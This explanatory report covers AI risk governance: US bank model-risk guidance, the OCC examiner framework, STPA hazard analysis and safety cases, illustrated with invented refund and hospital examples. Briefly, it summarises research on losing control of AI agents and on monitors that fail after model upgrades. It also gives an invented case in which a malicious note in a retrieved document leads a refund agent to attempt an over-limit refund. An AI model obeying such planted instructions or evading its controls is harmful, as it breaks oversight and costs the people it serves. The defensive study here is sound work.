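Bank supervisors have more experience with this approach. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which regulates US national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve called the guidance SR 11-7. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new rules by the law firm Orrick, identifies three parts of validation and a principle called effective challenge.

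Validators had to check a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions made sense. They also had to monitor the model in use and perform outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. For example, if a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A count of 215 would then be unremarkable, but 340 would be ten standard deviations too high and practically impossible if the model were correct.

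In a recession, though, many borrowers lose their income at once, and 340 defaults may be quite possible. A bank that relied only on outcomes analysis might not learn this until it had lost the money. A reviewer of the model's design could have questioned the assumption of independence earlier. This is why the guidance called for both kinds of check.

Effective challenge meant critical review by people with the incentives, competence and influence to find problems and get them fixed. A reviewer lacks the incentive if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks the influence if the trading desk can ignore them.

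SR 11-7 was guidance, but banks treated it as more than that. They had a strong reason to follow it because the regulator that issued it could also inspect their books. According to Orrick, it led to substantial spending on regular validation, documentation and separate teams, and industry feedback suggested that examiners were applying it more strictly than intended, especially to small local banks. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule for the purposes of congressional review.

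On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it. The new document is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. Orrick's comparison shows how much changed:

| Topic | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets over $30 billion |
| Definition of a model | Did not require complexity | Complex methods only; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
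| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to be objective, and standing to bring about change |
| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines and pay | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation in a much shorter form and adds that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies kept their power to act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds a missing validation can therefore no longer just cite the guidance, but has to show that the omission made the bank's conduct unsafe, unlawful or unsound. The OCC's news release presents the change as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden.

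The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as making a payment. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and said they would request information about them. Meanwhile, banks had to rely on their general risk management. American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but objects that the agencies removed it for these systems without replacing it.

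### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC responded to part of that objection on 4 November 2026, with a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI (or "SI", as federal agencies must now write). It groups 16 components under six pillars. The table applies them to an invented AI agent that refunds disputed card payments of up to $200:

| Pillar | What it covers | For the refund agent |
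|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | It may make refunds but may not close accounts |
| Risk | The consequences if its output or actions are unsuitable | The bank estimates the loss if the agent accepts every claim |
| Control | Measures that may prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | An employee must approve any refund above $200 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named manager receives a daily report |
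| Resilience | Detecting and containing failures while essential work continues | Staff can switch the agent off and process refunds by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to operate effectively | A tester submits a false claim for $5,000 each month to see whether it reaches an employee |

The bank's written rule about $200 would not count as assurance in the OCC's sense, because a software update could have disabled it last week. The monthly false claim could reveal that. The OCC places testing, records, checks on suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge under the assurance pillar.

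Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human control in the framework. With a human in the loop, somebody approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, somebody watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the volume of actions and on how serious and reversible their consequences are. If the refund agent handles 50,000 claims a day, nobody can approve each one, but a person watching the total might stop it after an unusual hour. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance.

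Its general principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the system is. An agent that wrongly accepted 50,000 claims in a day, at $200 each, would cost $10 million even if it were a short list of fixed rules. This departs from the April guidance, which excludes fixed rules as too simple and agentic AI as too new. A basic program with access to customers' money could fall outside that guidance and still get close attention from an examiner in November.

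The framework is still mild. The OCC writes mostly that banks "may" or "could" do things, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against the framework. It therefore fills the gap in what examiners look for but creates no new duty. Banks will probably study it anyway because, as Morrison Foerster points out, it shows what examiners may consider.

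### Federal agencies and state laws

The US government has stricter rules for its own systems. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to assess AI that could affect people's rights or safety before deploying it. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced it with M-25-21. This memo applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A program that decides benefit claims would normally count, but a chatbot that gives opening hours would not.

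M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI systems. An agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance and harmful effects, train its operators, and provide human oversight. It must also offer affected people a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply and were then to stop using any high-impact system that fell short.

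An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, with written reasons, if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer has to report waivers to OMB, but the agency that wants to use the system still makes the decision. Canada's government has a stronger outside check, according to Irigoyen and colleagues. Federal projects that automate decisions about people must complete a questionnaire that assigns them one of four levels, and those at the highest level need external peer review. The results are public, and the Treasury Board can suspend a project that doesn't follow the process.

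Some US states have tried to influence private companies by offering a legal defence. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It offered companies an affirmative defence, which lets a company escape liability even if the accusation is true. To qualify, a company had to have found and corrected the violation through its own testing, review or feedback, and otherwise to have followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a comparable defence to companies that discover a violation themselves and substantially follow NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework.

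Such a defence would give the bank in the first example another reason to test. If a lawsuit over the faulty program could cost it $2 million, a $300,000 test that might also protect it in court looks much more attractive. But the AI RMF has no pass mark, so a judge would have to decide what following it means. A bank with thorough records of weak tests might persuade the judge more easily than a bank with good tests and poor records.

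### What fixed duties cost

Precise duties can become outdated quickly. SR 11-7 suited statistical models whose assumptions a validator could list and examine. A large language model has no such list of assumptions, and its supplier may update it before a validator has finished. American Banker supports strong governance but concedes that rigid use of the old guidance was slowing thoughtful deployment. The EU's list of high-risk uses has a similar weakness. Dhiman reports that critics object that a system's category depends mainly on whether its intended purpose is on the list, rather than on measured likelihood and harm, and that general-purpose AI fits such categories poorly.

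Legislators can avoid some of this by writing broadly. The phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" may still make sense in 20 years, but the software company cannot tell from it whether 92% is enough. The detail has to come from standards, which experts can revise more easily than a law, and the EU's standards were late. The choice is therefore partly between rules that become outdated and rules that companies cannot apply until the standards arrive.

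Small firms also pay proportionally more. If the documents for a high-risk system cost €150,000 (an invented figure), that is 7.5% of annual revenue for a company earning €2 million and 0.03% for one earning €500 million. The EU acknowledges this problem. The Digital Omnibus extends some of the Act's concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones and softens a duty on staff training, partly because of the burden on smaller enterprises. Yet a company with ten employees can sell a scoring program to 50 banks, and exempting it because of its size would conflict with the OCC's principle that controls should be proportionate to consequences. Cheaper ways to comply, such as ready-made templates and shared test data, are therefore easier to justify than exemptions.

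The objection that duties reward form over substance is harder to answer. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a bank has a policy, but judging the bank's tests takes time and expertise. Dhiman cites critics who believe the AI Act relies heavily on procedural conformity instead of continuing, substantive assessment. American Banker warns that a committee, a policy and a list of approved tools can make a risk look managed when it isn't. It recommends auditable evidence that people follow the policy, with a defined consequence when they don't. For the refund agent, an examiner could ask to see what happened to last month's false claim for $5,000, or submit a new one during the visit.

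## The view from safety engineering that risk lies in the whole system

The monthly false claim for $5,000 tests a control the bank already knows it needs, so it can't reveal a danger nobody at the bank has thought of. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a method of looking for such dangers before anyone gets hurt. She starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every part of a system meets its specification. If she is right, a good score for an AI model can't establish that the system around it is safe.

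### Accidents in which nothing breaks

An anti-theft device in rental cars once brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill. A local rental company had installed the device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as every car parked on a ferry does. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes this case, in which no part of the cars or the ferries failed.

The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs so that its software could shut down the descent engines on landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. These signals were expected, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Verification could not have caught this error, because the requirements were incomplete.

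Engineers have traditionally divided a system into parts, estimated how often each part fails and combined the figures. If a lorry has two brakes that each fail once in 1,000 trips, and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in a million trips. That figure is wrong if one faulty program controls both brakes. Leveson and Thomas accept that the traditional approach suited older electromechanical machines, but argue that software has made interactions between parts much harder to foresee. They call safety an emergent property, meaning one that arises from how the parts interact. Preventing accidents then means keeping the whole system within safe limits, which involves managers, regulators and courts. Leveson calls this model of accidents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

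*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. One of its cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Press reports concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. But Uber was testing the car because the software was still unreliable, and it had hired an operator to take over when necessary. The operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check afterwards how operators behaved but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The case shows that a company can have a safeguard and hardly use it, but not how common such accidents are, because Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to fit existing categories of AI safety problem.

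Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, look more closely at the organisations behind the technology. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. A fraud model with an AUC of 0.9 has a 90% chance of rating a randomly chosen fraudulent payment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Kroll and colleagues regard good performance as necessary, but insist that a system that causes harm is unsafe whatever its score.

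Safety engineers count incentives, deadlines and the treatment of bad news as parts of the system. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The stress test had worked, but the bank disregarded its result, much as managers had disregarded engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

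### The 737 MAX and the cost of care

Kroll and colleagues also discuss Boeing's 737 MAX. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities for a new flight-control subsystem. It argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record on the KC-46 military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the subsystem differed in key ways on the MAX, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

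The tanker's record was good evidence about the tanker, but the subsystem there compared readings from two sensors, whereas on the MAX it could push the nose down because of a reading from one. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, so the case is not a pure example of an accident in which no part failed. But the software responded to the false readings as its designers had intended, and one bad sensor was so dangerous only because of decisions about design, training and disclosure.

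The other case is an algorithm that US hospitals used in the 2010s to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in 2019. The algorithm ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and next year's care will cost $9,000 for one and $6,000 for the other. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient higher.

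Obermeyer's team estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of those selected. The developer then worked with the team on a different target for the predictions, so the study is not evidence about the tools hospitals use now. Kroll and colleagues add that the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but did not realise that their choice of target concealed it.

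### STPA, step by step

Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The bank's refund agent, which needs an employee's approval for any refund above $200, can show how it works. (The further details here are also invented.)

The analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. They choose two: a customer suffers hardship because she doesn't get money she is owed, and the bank loses money by paying out what it doesn't owe.

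They then name the hazards:

- **H1:** a valid claim is still unpaid after ten days.
- **H2:** the refunds on a payment add up to more than the customer lost.

Neither hazard always causes a loss. A customer with savings can wait for a late refund, but another may miss her rent. A customer who is overpaid may return the extra money or withdraw it and disappear. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard, as in "the model misreads a claim", because analysts may then overlook other causes. They also suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

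The analysts rewrite each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. The bank must pay valid claims within ten days, and refunds must never exceed the customer's loss. They also add a constraint for when prevention fails. If the bank overpays, it must notice and recover the money.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls whom and with what feedback. The same information fits in a table:

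| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The agent | Sets its limit, pauses it, restarts it | A report each morning on refunds paid |
| Employee | Refunds above $200 | Approves or refuses them | The agent's summary of the claim |
| Agent | The payment system | Issues refunds up to $200 | Payment records, updated overnight |

Drawing this can expose a flaw before the analysis goes further. Here, the manager's report covers only refunds paid, so the manager learns nothing about customers the agent wrongly refused.

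The analysts now check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a command when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end it too soon or too late. Whether an action such as refunding $80 is safe depends on the context.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not refund a valid claim (H1) | The shop's name differs from the name on the card statement | An employee must review any refusal that a customer contests |
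| Given when harmful | The agent refunds a payment that the shop has already refunded (H2) | Shops' refunds reach the agent's records overnight | The agent must have up-to-date records of shops' refunds before it pays |
| Too late | The manager pauses the agent a day after it starts to overpay (H2) | The report arrives only in the morning | The manager must receive an alert within ten minutes of an unusual rise in refunds |
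| Ended too soon | The manager ends the pause while the fault remains (H2) | Nobody has to confirm the repair | The manager must not restart the agent until it passes a test |

The double refund can happen even when the model is accurate. Suppose a customer reports at noon that a shop charged her $80 for goods that never came. The shop refunds her at two o'clock. At three the bank's agent reads her claim, correctly judges that the goods never came, and pays her another $80. If this happens with 1 in 100 of the agent's 50,000 daily claims, the bank pays 500 customers a day whom shops have already refunded, which costs it 500 × $80 = $40,000.

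A more accurate model would not save any of this money. A test on last year's claims would probably miss the problem, because that year's records now include the shops' refunds.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen and how a safe command could fail to take effect. For example, the manager might pause the agent in time while the payment system keeps paying refunds already in its queue. The bank can turn these scenarios into design changes and new tests, such as a trial claim in which the shop's refund arrives an hour before the agent pays.

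### What STPA has found in AI systems

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action they identified was staff shutting the agent down too late, after it had produced something harmful. This could happen because a warning was stuck in a queue, or because staff saw the danger but had to follow a slow decision procedure. In AI companies' published safety frameworks, they found a named controller with the authority to expand a model's deployment, but none with the authority to restrict it. Companies may have such a person without mentioning them in public documents.

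Carlucci and colleagues also examined how good controls can weaken in ordinary use. A human reviewer who receives an agent's code together with the agent's explanation may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. An employee who approves large refunds from the agent's summary has the same problem. When a company upgrades its model, monitors it tuned to the old model may immediately become unsuitable. Tests of the model alone would not reveal these weaknesses. But Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that any of these problems occurs in practice.

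Identifying a hazard is more useful if designers can turn it into a rule that software enforces. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves a conflicting meeting and accidentally discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues. Using an adapted form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they derived the rules that an email must exclude information that is private to others and that the agent must notify every attendee after each change. A separate program would check each action before it happened, so safety would not depend on the agent's willingness or ability to follow instructions.

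Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. Without the rules, the checker quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With them, it found none among all sequences up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is strong evidence about the logical model, but the team had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a real product. The rules also depend on correct labels, so the program would not block the email if nobody had marked the appointment as private.

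STPA usually takes a lot of expert time. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used the language model GPT-4o to speed it up for an app that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 groups of stakeholders, found 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Finding the hazards with the model took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The list included dangers they would not otherwise have anticipated, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. But people still had to decide which hazards mattered. Fifty is several times the number that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three.

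The analysis tool can have hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that assist with safety analysis and found, among other things, that a tool could email a report with unresolved errors or fail to log a call to its language model.

These studies identify plausible hazards but do not measure whether accidents fell as a result. Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA in general, saying that in every comparison with traditional methods it found all the same causes and many more, at much lower cost. But they are proponents of the method, and their claim of lower cost fits poorly with Hong and colleagues' description of STPA as labour-intensive. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, also credits the systems approach with significantly reducing accident rates in aviation. Aircraft, training and regulation have improved too, so it is hard to know how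 much of the reduction is due to the approach.

### Checklists, metrics and the AI RMF

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that NIST tries to treat risk management as an activity of the whole organisation. Their criticism is about how organisations will apply the AI RMF. The framework prescribes no method, so each organisation has to interpret it, and an easy response is to create a new checklist or metric for every concern. Checklists can help people notice and discuss risks, but people in computing often treat them as standards to pass. The bank might tick "human oversight" because an employee approves large refunds, without asking what information that employee receives.

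They also doubt the value of a checklist that people can ignore without consequences. They see a better model in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its practitioners agree an "error budget" with managers in advance. If the target is 99.9% availability, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once those minutes are used up, new features may have to wait. Managers can often override this, but the process is designed to make that difficult.

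A defender of NIST could reply that the AI RMF already asks for system-level analysis. Under Map 1.6, design decisions should take socio-technical implications into account. Other subcategories cover components from suppliers and how the system behaves in use, and NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist.

This is a fair reply about the framework's text, but the framework doesn't tell an organisation how to do the analysis. STPA offers one way, so an organisation can use the two together. For instance, the hospital with the ranking tool could have used STPA for its work under Map, and drawn the route patient records took to the tool.

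A deeper disagreement concerns risk tolerance, which NIST leaves to each organisation. Kroll and colleagues want safety to mean that the system avoids the defined losses in every foreseen state, and they worry that risk management can make harm look acceptable. The bank could prevent most double refunds by waiting a day for the updated records. But some customers need the money today, and a bank that never wants to refuse a valid claim would have to pay many false ones. So even after a thorough STPA, somebody must decide which errors the bank will tolerate, and how many.

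### Imagination, probabilities and general-purpose models

STPA's results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to record the analysts' judgements so that others can check them. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. Analysts who work through all four will therefore consider every type of wrong command, but they may still miss circumstances in which a command would be wrong. The double refund, for example, would appear in the bank's table only if someone present knew that shops' refunds arrive overnight.

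Part of the remedy is to invite the right people, such as a clerk who handles refunds every day. Kroll and colleagues also recommend including critics with the power to affect decisions, much as bank supervisors did when they called for "effective challenge". Language models can suggest more possibilities, but Carlucci and colleagues, who used them, caution that the models can skew which possibilities analysts consider. The objection is a good reason not to treat a completed analysis as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify choosing an ordinary brainstorming session instead, since that depends even more on what people happen to think of.

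Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't tell a bank whether to spend money on preventing double refunds or wrong refusals. Leveson answers that the probabilities are often unknowable, because software and people don't fail at random like worn metal. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues likewise declined to rank their hazards, because figures based on public information would have looked more precise than they were.

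This answer is convincing for rare disasters and new systems, but less so for the refund agent, because the bank can count how often shops refund a payment on the day of the claim. The bank can use STPA to decide what to count, then use the figures to set priorities.

It is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose model that can do almost anything. A refund agent has a known task, but the language model inside it may also write poems and answer legal questions for other customers. For this reason, Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with specific tasks. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to develop prompts that help analysts work out how people could lose control of an AI system. They concentrated on a simple control structure and did not fully address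 systems with several AI agents or systems that modify themselves. They leave open whether the approach would work for artificial general intelligence.

A partial solution is for the model's supplier to analyse its own organisation and for each customer to analyse its own use of the model. The bank would then include the supplier in its control structure, as a controller that can change the agent's behaviour with an update. To keep its analysis valid, the bank would need advance notice of each update, which it could require in its contract with the supplier.

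## The view that safety claims need a written argument and evidence

A bank could analyse its refund agent carefully, arrange to be notified of every update and still release an unsafe system. Some regulators and safety engineers therefore want the owner to write down what it claims about the particular system, why the claim should hold and what evidence supports it. This document is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a common definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The burden of proof falls on the owner, so an inspector doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

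### From nuclear power to AI

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations in 1992 required them for offshore oil and gas installations, and railways and the armed forces adopted them too. In each industry the regulator sets a goal, and the owner has to argue that its design meets that goal. A safety case must explain why test results make a system safe enough, whereas under the AI RMF an organisation can report that it tested a system without explaining this.

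The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published outlines of safety cases, including one for the claim that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Most AI safety cases focus on release and argue that the finished model showed no dangerous behaviour in tests. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in showing this. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. AI developers can't specify a model's behaviour as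 closely as engineers specify a turbine, so they have less to say about design. But they choose the training data, and a safety case could explain what they left out and why.

### A case for a tool that summarises patients' notes

Suppose the hospital that phones discharged patients wants a language model to summarise each patient's notes, so a nurse can read one page instead of thirty before calling. (The tool and its figures are invented.) The hospital's case has five parts.

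The **claim** is that the tool is acceptably safe for nurses preparing these calls.

The **context** limits the claim to version 3 of the model, adult patients and typed notes in English. The claim also depends on the nurse having the full record on the same screen and on nobody prescribing from the summary. If a doctor in the emergency department starts using the tool, the hospital needs another case.

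The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim. Mistakes about medicines and allergies would be the most dangerous, so ordinary software copies those lists from the record and the model never rewrites them. Other serious mistakes are rare, nurses notice most of them, and the hospital will find out if the tool gets worse.

The **evidence** supports each step:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
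|---|---|
| Medicines and allergies match the record | A software test on 1,000 records found no differences |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 summaries contain another serious mistake | Two doctors compared 300 summaries with the full notes and found none |
| Nurses notice most serious mistakes | Nurses caught 34 of 40 mistakes that the hospital had planted |
| The hospital will find out if the tool gets worse | A pilot of weekly checks on 50 summaries detected a deliberately weakened model |

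If 1 summary in 100 contains a serious mistake and nurses miss 6 in 40, then 0.15% of summaries will mislead a nurse. At 60 calls a week, that is about five a year, and the medical director has to decide whether that is acceptable. A principle in British safety regulation is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If a cheap change to the screen would help nurses catch more mistakes, the hospital should make it before signing.

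The last part is the list of **doubts** that would defeat the claim if they proved correct. Engineers call them defeaters.

- The 300 test summaries may have come from unusually simple patients. The hospital can answer this one, because it drew them at random from a recent month's discharges.
- The two doctors may have overlooked omissions. A third doctor repeated 50 of the comparisons and agreed with all of them, which reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it.
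- The nurses knew they were in a trial and may check less carefully on a busy Friday. The hospital has no answer yet, so it records the doubt as open and plans to slip made-up patients into ordinary shifts.

The open doubt affects the estimate a good deal. If nurses stopped checking altogether, the five misleading summaries a year would become 31.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for AI, with seven families of evidence that range from experiments and expert judgement to formal proofs and data from use. It also says that safety cases are difficult to borrow from aviation and nuclear power, because systems in those fields have clear boundaries, stable designs and known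 ways of failing, while a generative model may have none of these.

### When the supplier updates the model

Six months later the supplier replaces version 3 of the model with version 4. The hospital needs to know which of its evidence still holds, and a proposal of November 2026 includes a method for working this out. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED* (the name stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design), attaches to each piece of evidence an expiry date, the exact configuration that the owner tested and a list of the components on which the result depends. The effect of a change then follows from its size and from how heavily the evidence depends on the changed component. Srivastava's default rules give these results for a major change of model:

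| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Effect of version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the copied lists | None | Still valid |
| Comparison of 300 summaries | Critical | Invalid |
| Trial with planted mistakes | Relevant | Needs a new test |
| Pilot of the weekly checks | Peripheral | Needs a review |

The hospital has no evidence of how often version 4 makes serious mistakes on these patients' notes, though version 4 may well write better summaries than version 3. That step in the argument is now unresolved, so the main claim loses its support. The nurses' trial is also in doubt, because a more fluent model might make mistakes that are harder to spot. The hospital can keep version 3 while it repeats the tests, if the supplier allows that, or have nurses read the full notes for a few weeks. It doesn't need to repeat the test of the copied lists.

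The method relies on the hospital knowing what its evidence depends on and hearing about every change. Fifty minor patches, each too small to require a new test, might also add up to as much change as a new version. Srivastava says organisations should limit this cumulative change but has not worked out how.

### Attempts to add numbers

The hospital's estimate of five misleading summaries a year is a very small probabilistic risk assessment. This method divides a possible accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study's analysts used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure through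 each safeguard that might stop it.

Leveson's doubts about failure probabilities for software apply to AI too. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

The adaptation uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and the areas of life it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and record each assumption. They also consider harms that could arise when the system works well, as well as when it fails. The notes tool might harm a patient by summarising badly, or it might summarise so well for a year that nurses stop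 opening the record.

Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the framework into a workbook that produces a report card of estimated risks. A completed workbook doesn't show that the estimates are right, though critics can challenge the assumptions it records. Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues. After a workshop with 22 experts, they list the validation of AI risk models among the field's open questions. They also note that the code of practice accompanying the EU AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most advanced models, although experts do not agree on what that is.

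For harm that follows from a failure, Srivastava's R-BED multiplies likelihood by severity as usual, but splits the likelihood in two:

Expected loss = probability of failure × probability that the failure causes harm × average severity of that harm

Each factor needs its own evidence. Tests of the model provide evidence for the first, and tests of the safeguards provide it for the second. Srivastava deals separately with harm that comes from misuse or from a system that works as intended. R-BED accounts for consequences through rules, without an overall score and without converting injuries or lost dignity into money. If a harm would be severe or irreversible, the owner may not fully deploy the system while a related claim is unresolved, and the evidence can't come only from the team that built the system. Monitoring is also more frequent where consequences are grave and the controls or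 evidence are weak.

Srivastava has applied R-BED only to an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 imaginary tests, a malicious note in a retrieved document led the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. A separate control blocked all 25 forced attempts, but 25 were too few to meet the threshold Srivastava had set beforehand, so the claim stayed unresolved. After a stronger control blocked all 60 attempts, the rules allowed a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests. The example shows that someone can follow the procedure through to a definite answer. Srivastava states seven hypotheses about whether R-BED improves decisions, but nobody has tested them.

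*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), another proposal from November 2026, calls for an estimate of risk that changes with each interaction. The software would predict how an AI system will behave, measure how surprising its actual behaviour is, and infer whether the most likely source of risk is the data, the hardware or the model. It could then restrict that component.

In an invented example, an assistant answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant confidently answers that a combination of two drugs needs no special monitoring. CENTRY measures surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, which here is −ln(0.04) = 3.2, above the alarm level of 2.5. It then puts the probability of raised risk at 98% for the data, 1% for the hardware and 4% for the model. It disables an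 unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

Banerjee and Raju assumed all these numbers and say the numbers are not evidence that CENTRY works. They prove, among other theorems, that the risk ratings approach the true risk if the data are informative and the statistical model fits the system well. They describe the division into data, hardware and model as a first approximation. This division leaves out human oversight, so if nurses at the hospital stopped checking summaries while the tool behaved as usual, CENTRY in its basic form could miss the growing danger. It could also miss a fault present from the start, because such a fault might not look surprising. Banerjee and Raju propose damaging one component on purpose to see whether its risk rating rises. If CENTRY passed such a test on the notes tool, the hospital could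 add CENTRY's ratings to the evidence in the case.

### Whether the owner must understand the model

None of the evidence in the hospital's case explains how the language model produces a summary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by studying the computations inside a model. Some people think an organisation should not use AI in sensitive work until someone can explain these computations. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that understanding these computations provides useful evidence, but deny that it should be the deciding factor in whether to deploy a system.

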